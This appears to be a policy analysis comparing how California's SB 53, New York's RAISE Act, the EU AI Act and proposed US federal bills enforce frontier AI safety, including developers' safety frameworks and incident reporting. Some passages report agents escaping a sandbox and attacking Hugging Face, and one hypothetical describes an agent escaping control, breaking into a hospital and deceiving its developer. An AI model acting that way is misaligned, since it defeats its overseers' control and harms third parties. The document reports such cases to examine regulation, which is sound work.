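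The 2026 proposals offered federal safety rules in exchange for preemption of state laws. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would have preempted state laws for three years and "federalized" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

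In July, Obernolte introduced the frontier rules as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and Trahan was one of its five original cosponsors (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The bill would set national standards for transparency, audits, incident reports and risk assessments to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

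Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then will expire. A bill that only stops state regulation now has little chance of passing, and Trump might not sign a strict safety law that lets states add their own rules. A compromise like the June draft seems the most likely way for Congress to override SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

### Proposed federal penalties

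Preemption would not necessarily weaken enforcement. Under the June draft, penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. A developer that failed to publish a required document for 90 days could face a penalty of up to $90 million, compared with $1 million in California if a court treated the missing document as one violation. A single violation would have to last 392 days for the penalty to match the EU's maximum fine for OpenAI, based on the company's 2025 revenue.

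The US attorney general would bring these cases, and state attorneys general could do so in some circumstances (DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). California and New York might lose their own laws but still be able to sue. The draft would protect both employees and contractors who report violations, while SB 53 does not cover contractors.

The main weakness is that enforcement would depend on the administration in office. An attorney general who dislikes AI regulation could choose not to use a penalty of $1 million a day. The frontier rules would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

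A separate bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security order AI systems to be shut down if it considers them capable of "catastrophic harm". Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that the bill's sponsors cited the Hugging Face hack. Neither California's nor New York's frontier law gives officials a similar power.

### The Federal Trade Commission

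The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, is already investigating AI developers under existing law. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could be costly and could change how the company designs its models.

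The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company says that outside experts test all its models and then skips the tests, the FTC could call the statement deceptive without relying on SB 53. But it usually cannot collect a civil penalty for a first deceptive practice. It normally obtains an order that tells the company how to behave, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation.

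That second stage can be very expensive. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating a 2012 FTC privacy order, far more than any penalty discussed so far under the frontier laws. An FTC order on AI safety could last many years and would apply nationwide. But it would bind only the company that received it, and the FTC cannot make every developer publish a framework.

The Justice Department may also take enforcement action against AI companies. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) reported in November that a new group would coordinate the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI.

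### Constitutional objections

A developer could ask a court to strike down SB 53 or the RAISE Act, or challenge the law in its defence if an attorney general sued. It would probably have the same four arguments in either case.

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech from people and companies. Courts more readily uphold rules that require a business to state plain facts about its product than rules that require it to give an opinion on a disputed subject. A model's release date is plainly a fact, but an assessment of whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon is closer to an opinion.

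The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes, and a company could argue that making it publish a trade secret takes its property by destroying the secret. This is a weak objection to the two frontier laws because companies may redact trade secrets from the documents they publish.

A law can be challenged as vague if it doesn't give people a fair idea of what it requires. California and New York both define catastrophic risk with figures for casualties and damage, which helps them defend their laws, but a developer could complain that neither explains how a court should judge the severity of a violation.

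**Interstate commerce.** Courts sometimes strike down state laws that burden business in other states. In the December order, the administration argues that some state AI laws regulate beyond their borders. SB 53 is more exposed to this argument than the RAISE Act, which applies only to models with a connection to New York. But the Supreme Court made the argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California ban on pork from cruelly confined pigs even though most of the affected farms were in other states.

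### xAI's suit over training data

The best test of these objections is xAI's suit against a different California law, AB 2013. Since 1 January 2026, it has required generative AI developers to publish a summary of their training data, covering 12 topics such as the data's sources, whether they paid for it and whether it contains personal information. The law has no penalty of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law.

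xAI sued on 29 December 2025. It makes three arguments, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*: the law compels speech, destroys valuable trade secrets and is unconstitutionally vague. Bonta replied that the summaries give consumers facts about a product, which he called "classic commercial speech" in a brief summarised in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

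In the latest ruling, on 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's law while the case continues. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech and applied an intermediate test, which requires the state to have a substantial reason for the rule but not an overwhelming one. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), he criticised xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

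xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that the court heard the case on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The law remains in force, and the appeal concerns only whether to suspend it for xAI for now.

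### How a ruling could reach SB 53

The effect on SB 53 depends more on the Ninth Circuit's reasons than on which side wins. If the court accepts xAI's argument for "strict scrutiny", California would need a compelling reason for each disclosure and could demand no more than necessary. Few laws survive that test, and other developers could use the ruling against SB 53. Transformer notes that a decision based only on trade secrets or vagueness would be less dangerous to SB 53.

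Even the intermediate test would encourage lawsuits. Ben Rashkovich of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which filed a brief against xAI, told Transformer that repeated requests for injunctions could cause AI laws to be paused and restarted unpredictably. He thinks the courts will probably side with California. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which signed the brief, also thinks xAI is unlikely to win, but considers the possible damage great.

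SB 53 may be harder to defend than AB 2013. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that required online businesses to report on how their services might harm children, because the requirement forced them to give opinions on a contested subject. A developer challenging SB 53 would compare its catastrophic-risk assessments to those reports.

A ruling on climate disclosures from 9 November 2026 supports the same conclusion. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*, the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked rules on reporting indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. The basic facts in a transparency report resemble the emissions that companies must still report, while an assessment of catastrophic risk looks more like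 the blocked financial-risk report.

California would have good answers to a First Amendment challenge. SB 53 lets each developer choose its own methods and thresholds and does not tell it what to conclude. Preventing mass casualties is about as compelling a reason as a state can have. The rule against misleading statements would be the safest part of the law, since the First Amendment does not protect fraud.

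A Ninth Circuit ruling would not bind courts in New York, which is in a different circuit, though judges there would consider it. A loss for SB 53 also would not end California's suit against OpenAI, because that suit relies on older, more general laws.

Anthropic supported SB 53 and OpenAI has asked California to strengthen it, so either company would look inconsistent if it sued to overturn the law. This makes an early challenge less likely, but a developer facing a large penalty might still raise the constitutional objections.

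### US pressure on EU fines

American courts and Congress cannot stop the Commission from fining a provider under the AI Act, but the US government can retaliate economically if it does. In February 2025 Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign fines and digital rules aimed at American companies. Bloomberg reported that in April the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission objecting to the draft Code of Practice for AI providers.

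The threats became more specific after large fines. In September 2025 the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business, and Trump threatened an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act, which allows tariffs against unfair foreign practices. After the fine on X that December, the US Trade Representative named European companies that could face restrictions in America, including the AI developer Mistral. The State Department also barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who oversaw the EU's digital laws, from entering the United States.

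Some evidence suggests that the pressure worked. The Financial Times reported in March 2025 that the Commission planned modest fines for Apple and Meta partly to avoid a confrontation with Trump. Reuters reported that the Commission delayed its September decision to fine Google after its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, objected, although it imposed the fine within days. Critics also point to the AI Omnibus, which postponed parts of the AI Act after lobbying by the US government and technology companies.

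The Commission denies trading enforcement for lower tariffs. Its spokespeople say that the EU has a sovereign right to regulate its market, that the rules apply to every company regardless of nationality, and that enforcement is separate from trade negotiations. When Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, linked lower steel tariffs to looser digital rules in November 2025, Teresa Ribera, the commissioner for competition, called the link "blackmail".

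Trade pressure has not stopped the Commission from fining American companies, though reports of delay and restraint suggest that it has affected the timing of some decisions and perhaps the size of some fines. The Commission fined X 11 days after Lutnick's offer and fined Google again in July 2026. The Omnibus left the AI Act's dates for GPAI providers unchanged, although European companies and governments had also asked for a delay to the Act.

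Outsiders would find it much harder to detect a case that the Commission never opened. The AI Act gives the Commission wide discretion over whether to investigate and how much to fine, and most providers of the most capable models are American. If the Commission settles its first cases through dialogue, it could be doing so because it usually prefers cooperation or because it wants to avoid new US tariffs, and readers may not be able to tell which from the published decisions.

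## Does uneven enforcement pull companies towards one practice?

Developers could respond to uneven enforcement by building one compliance programme to the strictest standard that anyone enforces and using it everywhere. The law professor Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect" when the standard comes from the EU. Developers could instead meet strict rules only where breaking them is expensive, and do the minimum elsewhere.

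If companies run one programme everywhere, they would use a single framework for both California and the EU, and the documents they write for everyone would include duties found only in EU law. A company that refused to sign the Code of Practice would also behave much like one that signed. If companies do only the minimum outside the EU, they would apply EU procedures only in the EU and report incidents only where the law requires it. They would also weaken their promises where a government can penalise them for breaking one.

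Some parts of compliance are much easier to split by region than others. A company normally trains a model once and runs the expensive tests once, and any safeguards it trains into the model apply everywhere the model is released. But it can easily word a promise differently for each region or inform some regulators and not others. In documents published since late 2025, companies mostly share tests and text across the three regimes, but tailor what they promise and which regulators they inform.

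Similarities between companies' frameworks are weak evidence on their own that the laws pull companies towards one practice, because companies wrote frameworks before any law required them. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the think tank GovAI, Williams and Freund note that Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, that 11 other companies followed, and that these texts became a basis for all three laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the state bills that passed were modest and mirrored industry practice. Changes that companies made shortly before a legal deadline are better evidence of the laws' effect.

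### Four companies' frameworks

| Company | Document for California | Document for the EU | Separate voluntary policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | The same text, as the public summary of a fuller framework | Preparedness Framework |
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework | Apparently the same text | Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework | Apparently the same text | None |
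| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | Apparently the same text | None |

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, is the clearest case of one document covering two regimes. It is both OpenAI's frontier AI framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework it keeps under the Code. OpenAI uses "systemic risk" to cover the risks in both laws, and it treats the EU's model report and California's transparency report as one document. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has drafted a template for frontier developers. Its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws mainly on the Code's safety chapter and, to a lesser extent, on the common elements of frontier AI safety policies.

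A few of OpenAI's promises apply only in the EU and have no equivalent in California. OpenAI will decide at least every six months whether to update the model reports for its most capable models. If it finds that it has not followed the Code, it will write and carry out a remediation plan. The directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, its provider for EU purposes, oversee systemic risk there. Californians use the same models, so they would probably benefit if a six-monthly check uncovered a danger.

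The best evidence for one global programme is that four companies now cover harmful manipulation, a risk that includes using a model to run influence operations or interfere with elections. Neither state's definition of catastrophic risk covers it, but the Code lists it among four risks that signatories must always assess. In December, Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) did not mention it, but by July 2026 Anthropic listed it among the risks its compliance framework covers. xAI added it between December and June, and OpenAI and Google cover it too.

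OpenAI and Google don't yet do much about manipulation. OpenAI sets no risk levels for it, Google sets one, and both call their approach exploratory.

The European Commission receives more information than the public does. Under the safety chapter of its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), signatories give the Commission's AI Office their full framework within five business days of confirming it, and a full report on each new model by the time they release it. They need to publish only summaries, and only where that helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. California and New York get the published framework and, from large developers, confidential summaries of internal risks. Two companies with similar public documents may therefore be giving the Commission very different information.

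The wording of the companies' frameworks is also converging. xAI's (2026) framework, which took effect on 30 June, has two consecutive sentences on residual risk that match OpenAI's word for word, and another that closely follows Google's. One of the sentences shared with OpenAI refers to "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". OpenAI sets out tiers for three of its four categories, but xAI's chapters on risk contain none, so readers can check the procedure this sentence describes at OpenAI but not at xAI.

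### Does signing the Code make a difference?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. According to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), companies that don't sign lack the legal certainty that signatories get, though the AI Act still binds them.

The published documents of signatories and non-signatories look fairly alike. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. It criticises the frameworks as a group for having "weak teeth" and sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority over decisions. xAI's June text cites the Code for its terminology and choice of risks, as expected of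 a company that signed the relevant chapter.

Meta improved its framework without signing the EU's code of practice, which suggests that the AI Act and SB 53 matter more than signing. But a framework shows only what a company is willing to publish, and conduct is harder to compare. OpenAI signed the whole code and still lost control of its test agents in July 2026. The clearest practical difference is that signatories have accepted fixed deadlines for reporting incidents, whereas the Act requires Meta only to report them "without undue delay".

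A company can also keep a product out of a strict market instead of raising its standards everywhere or splitting them by region. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next multimodal models from the EU because regulation there was too unpredictable. Its main concern was data protection law, and the GPAI duties had not yet begun.

### One incident, three reports

| | California | New York | EU Code of Practice |
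|---|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
| When it starts | When the developer discovers the incident | When it determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that one occurred | When it becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | DFS office | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
| Later reports | Optional amendments | Optional amendments | At least every four weeks until resolved, then a final report within 60 days |

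The Code's deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. Signatories have two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. California and New York both require a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

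Suppose a large developer's agent, running on a model already sold in the EU, escapes the company's control and breaks into a European hospital's computers. The break-in delays treatment, and a patient is seriously hurt. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, engineers find logs showing that the agent very likely played a role. They confirm this on Wednesday.

- **Tuesday 2 March, 9 a.m.:** If other patients are still in imminent danger, the developer must have told a suitable authority under both state laws.
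- **Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m.:** New York's DFS office must have a report, because Monday's logs were enough for a reasonable belief.
- **Saturday 6 March:** The AI Office must have an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach, if the company counted as aware on Monday. If the attack had irreversibly disrupted the hospital, the limit could have been 3 March.
- **Tuesday 16 March:** California's Office of Emergency Services must have a report. The developer might argue for 18 March, on the ground that it discovered the incident only when it confirmed it.

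The incident reports differ in length as well as timing. According to IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, New York requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. California requires the same. The Code also requires the chain of events, the harm and the victims, the company's response and, later, a root cause analysis.

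A developer that can brief New York within 72 hours will have most of the facts the other regulators need. New York's deadline will therefore often determine how quickly a developer investigates, even though the state's penalties are far below the EU's. This supports the idea of building one programme to the strictest standard, if strictness is measured by the deadline rather than the penalty.

If nobody had been hurt and the agent had not deceived its developer, the EU report would still be due on Saturday, because a serious cybersecurity breach must be reported even when it injures no one. Neither California nor New York would normally require a report. The Hugging Face attack was close to this scenario, and OpenAI notified the Commission under the AI Act.

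OpenAI's framework describes one process for investigating incidents, followed by a separate decision under each applicable law about whether a report is required or some other outreach is advisable. OpenAI may have voluntarily told California's Office of Emergency Services about the attack, but outsiders cannot tell because such reports are confidential.

### The same words before different readers

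According to Morrison Foerster, California and New York require identical frameworks and transparency reports. A developer can therefore publish one document for both states, though it can still have different duties in each.

California and New York both require a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" version of a model. A company's framework must explain how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so the company writes the first definition. Suppose that definition excludes an update that makes a model much better at finding security flaws. In New York, the DFS office could issue a rule that any large gain in hacking ability counts. California's Office of Emergency Services can't issue such a rule, so the state's attorney general would have to sue and persuade a judge that the definition was too narrow. The company could keep using it in the meantime.

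The gap is wider for external evaluation. In its framework, OpenAI says that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts" when assessing risks, so in California it would not breach the framework by consulting none. That wording would not satisfy the Code, which requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed or a proper search finds nobody suitable. The AI Office can ask who tested the model, with what access, and why the company chose them.

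### Vague promises cost less

California and New York can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, so a precise promise exposes the developer to a penalty that a vague one rarely would.

xAI's two frameworks show what a company can gain by being less precise. xAI (2025), in the version it wrote for California, named the benchmarks it used and set two numerical conditions for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. xAI planned to add more thresholds. In the June 2026 version, the chapters on assessing and accepting risk contain no figures and no named benchmarks. xAI promises to proceed only if it determines that the risks are "acceptable".

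The old numbers were not demanding, since a model that lied in 49% of the pressured answers would have passed. But MASK is public, so an outside researcher could have run it on a new version of xAI's chatbot, Grok, and sent a bad result to the attorney general. Nobody outside xAI can easily test whether a risk was acceptable to xAI. Outside testing matters because SB 53 has no systematic way to check compliance, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out. Enforcement therefore depends on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions.

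The June text is harder to enforce overall, but it is stronger in other ways and more thorough. To prevent cyberattacks, xAI relied in December on its basic policy of refusing harmful requests, because its models were weaker than human professionals. In June it made cyberattacks a core risk and added filters and monitoring. It also widened its security goal from "a motivated non-state actor" to include insiders and state-sponsored attackers.

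Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends a level of security for models that reach a dangerous capability level, but the company may proceed without it if it judges its security adequate on other grounds, such as matching the protection of similar models. If Google finds an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, it will "aim to share" information with the authorities. The framework's governance section is one paragraph long and does not identify who can block a release. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a GovAI researcher, calls that section thin.

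OpenAI's framework contains at least one concrete statement that could cost the company money: "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default." A sandbox is a sealed test environment, and egress means outgoing connections. OpenAI published this statement two months before its agents got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, would need a promise like this one if he wanted to add an SB 53 claim to his lawsuit.

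OpenAI could reply that a sandbox that fails is still a sandbox, that "by default" allows exceptions, and that the sentence appears in a list of measures against disloyal staff. Bonta might still win, so a company lawyer revising the framework next year would have an obvious reason to delete the line, even though it describes a good practice.

### Moving ambitious promises elsewhere

A company can also continue to make precise promises, but in a document that isn't its legal framework. Anthropic did this in December 2025, when it adopted a new compliance framework for SB 53 and described its older Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. OpenAI (2026) did something similar in May, keeping its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law and putting its regulatory obligations in a new document. Three months earlier, the Midas Project had accused it of breaking SB 53 by not following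 the Preparedness Framework.

In its December announcement, Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would stop developers from quietly abandoning their commitments. On 24 February 2026, it removed the best-known commitment in its voluntary policy, which implied that it would pause development or deployment if it could not keep risks acceptable. Williams and Freund report that it also turned some stronger security measures into recommendations for the whole industry. Because the voluntary policy is separate from Anthropic's legal framework, removing the pause commitment did not breach that framework.

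Anthropic made this change openly and gave reasons other than SB 53, so it would be wrong to blame the law. Anthropic's main reason was that a company which pauses alone may fall behind less careful rivals. It also argued that the old policy discouraged it from admitting that a model had reached a dangerous level. Williams and Freund add that the pause always had an escape clause, and that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and introduced regular risk reports. They were initially rather negative about the new policy but became more positive as they studied it. The Future of Life Institute remains critical and wants Anthropic to reverse changes made in the new policy.

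There is a reasonable case for two documents, because companies might stop publishing their ambitions if every one could lead to a lawsuit. Voluntary policies are also subject to some legal limits, since a materially false statement about catastrophic risk violates SB 53 wherever it appears. But readers may not realise that the company can change the more impressive document without legal consequences. The GovAI review of Google's framework argues that separating the documents was unnecessary and tentatively welcomes Google's decision to keep one text.

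### Does EU review make frameworks more precise?

Uneven enforcement should pull companies towards one practice, at least in the version of their safety frameworks that officials read. The Code requires signatories to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. The AI Office can ask what a vague phrase means, and the Commission can fine a provider for an incomplete or misleading answer to a formal request. A provider also gains much less from promising little, because Article 55 applies whatever it promises.

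Some of the 2026 texts became more specific before the Commission's powers began in August. OpenAI set three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. In April, Google added an earlier warning level for some risks, so that it starts to act before a model becomes severely dangerous. It also raised its recommended security for several kinds of misuse to protect against insiders and well-resourced criminals. xAI became less specific about numbers, although it is bound by the same chapter of the Code.

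All these versions came out before the Commission could fine anyone under the AI Act's GPAI rules, so they show how companies prepared for enforcement but are weak evidence of its effects. The Commission has not published an assessment of any company's framework. A better test will be whether the next annual updates restore figures like xAI's or name the people who can stop a release.

Even strict EU review might not help California much. If the AI Office demands a numerical threshold, a company can put it in the confidential framework and leave the public summary vague. California can enforce only the framework that the company adopted for SB 53, which at OpenAI is the public text. The Commission could then enforce the threshold, but California could not. This may not affect the model's safety, because the company has to meet the threshold anyway. It matters if the Commission decides not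 to act on a breach, because California's attorney general could not enforce the threshold instead.

### When does compliance with one law count towards another?

In August 2025, while SB 53 was still before the legislature, OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they signed a parallel framework such as the Code, or a safety agreement with a federal agency. In the company's letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) argued that conflicting rules would burden American companies and that federal and international bodies could do tests that a state could not, including ones that need classified expertise.

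The argument about testing is sound, since neither state has a body equipped to test a frontier model. But under Lehane's proposal, a company would have complied by signing the Code. If it then ignored the Code, California would have had to rely on the Commission to act. The legislature did not adopt the proposal.

California and New York allow a much narrower form of recognition, in which a developer can meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that the state has designated as equivalent. New York also requires such a developer to send the DFS office copies of its federal reports when it files them. Following the federal standard would save a developer from preparing two versions of an incident report, but it would still need a framework and transparency reports.

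Neither state recognises the other's rules or the EU's. New York's law describes its duties as "cumulative" with those under other laws, so in the hospital example the developer has to report three times. In the EU, a company that hasn't signed the Code could offer its Californian framework as evidence that it complies by other means. The Commission would probably find it useful but insufficient, because a framework can satisfy SB 53 even if the safeguards it describes are weak.

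A company can also bring one regime's rules into another by accident. OpenAI adopted its Frontier Governance Framework as its framework for California, including the parts about the EU. If it skipped the six-monthly check of its model reports or never wrote a promised remediation plan, Bonta could argue that it had failed to follow its own framework and seek up to $1 million for each violation. OpenAI would answer that those promises concern only the EU, where its Irish company is responsible. SB 53 makes no exception for promises written for another regulator, so a company that wants to avoid this argument has a reason to publish separate frameworks for the EU and California.
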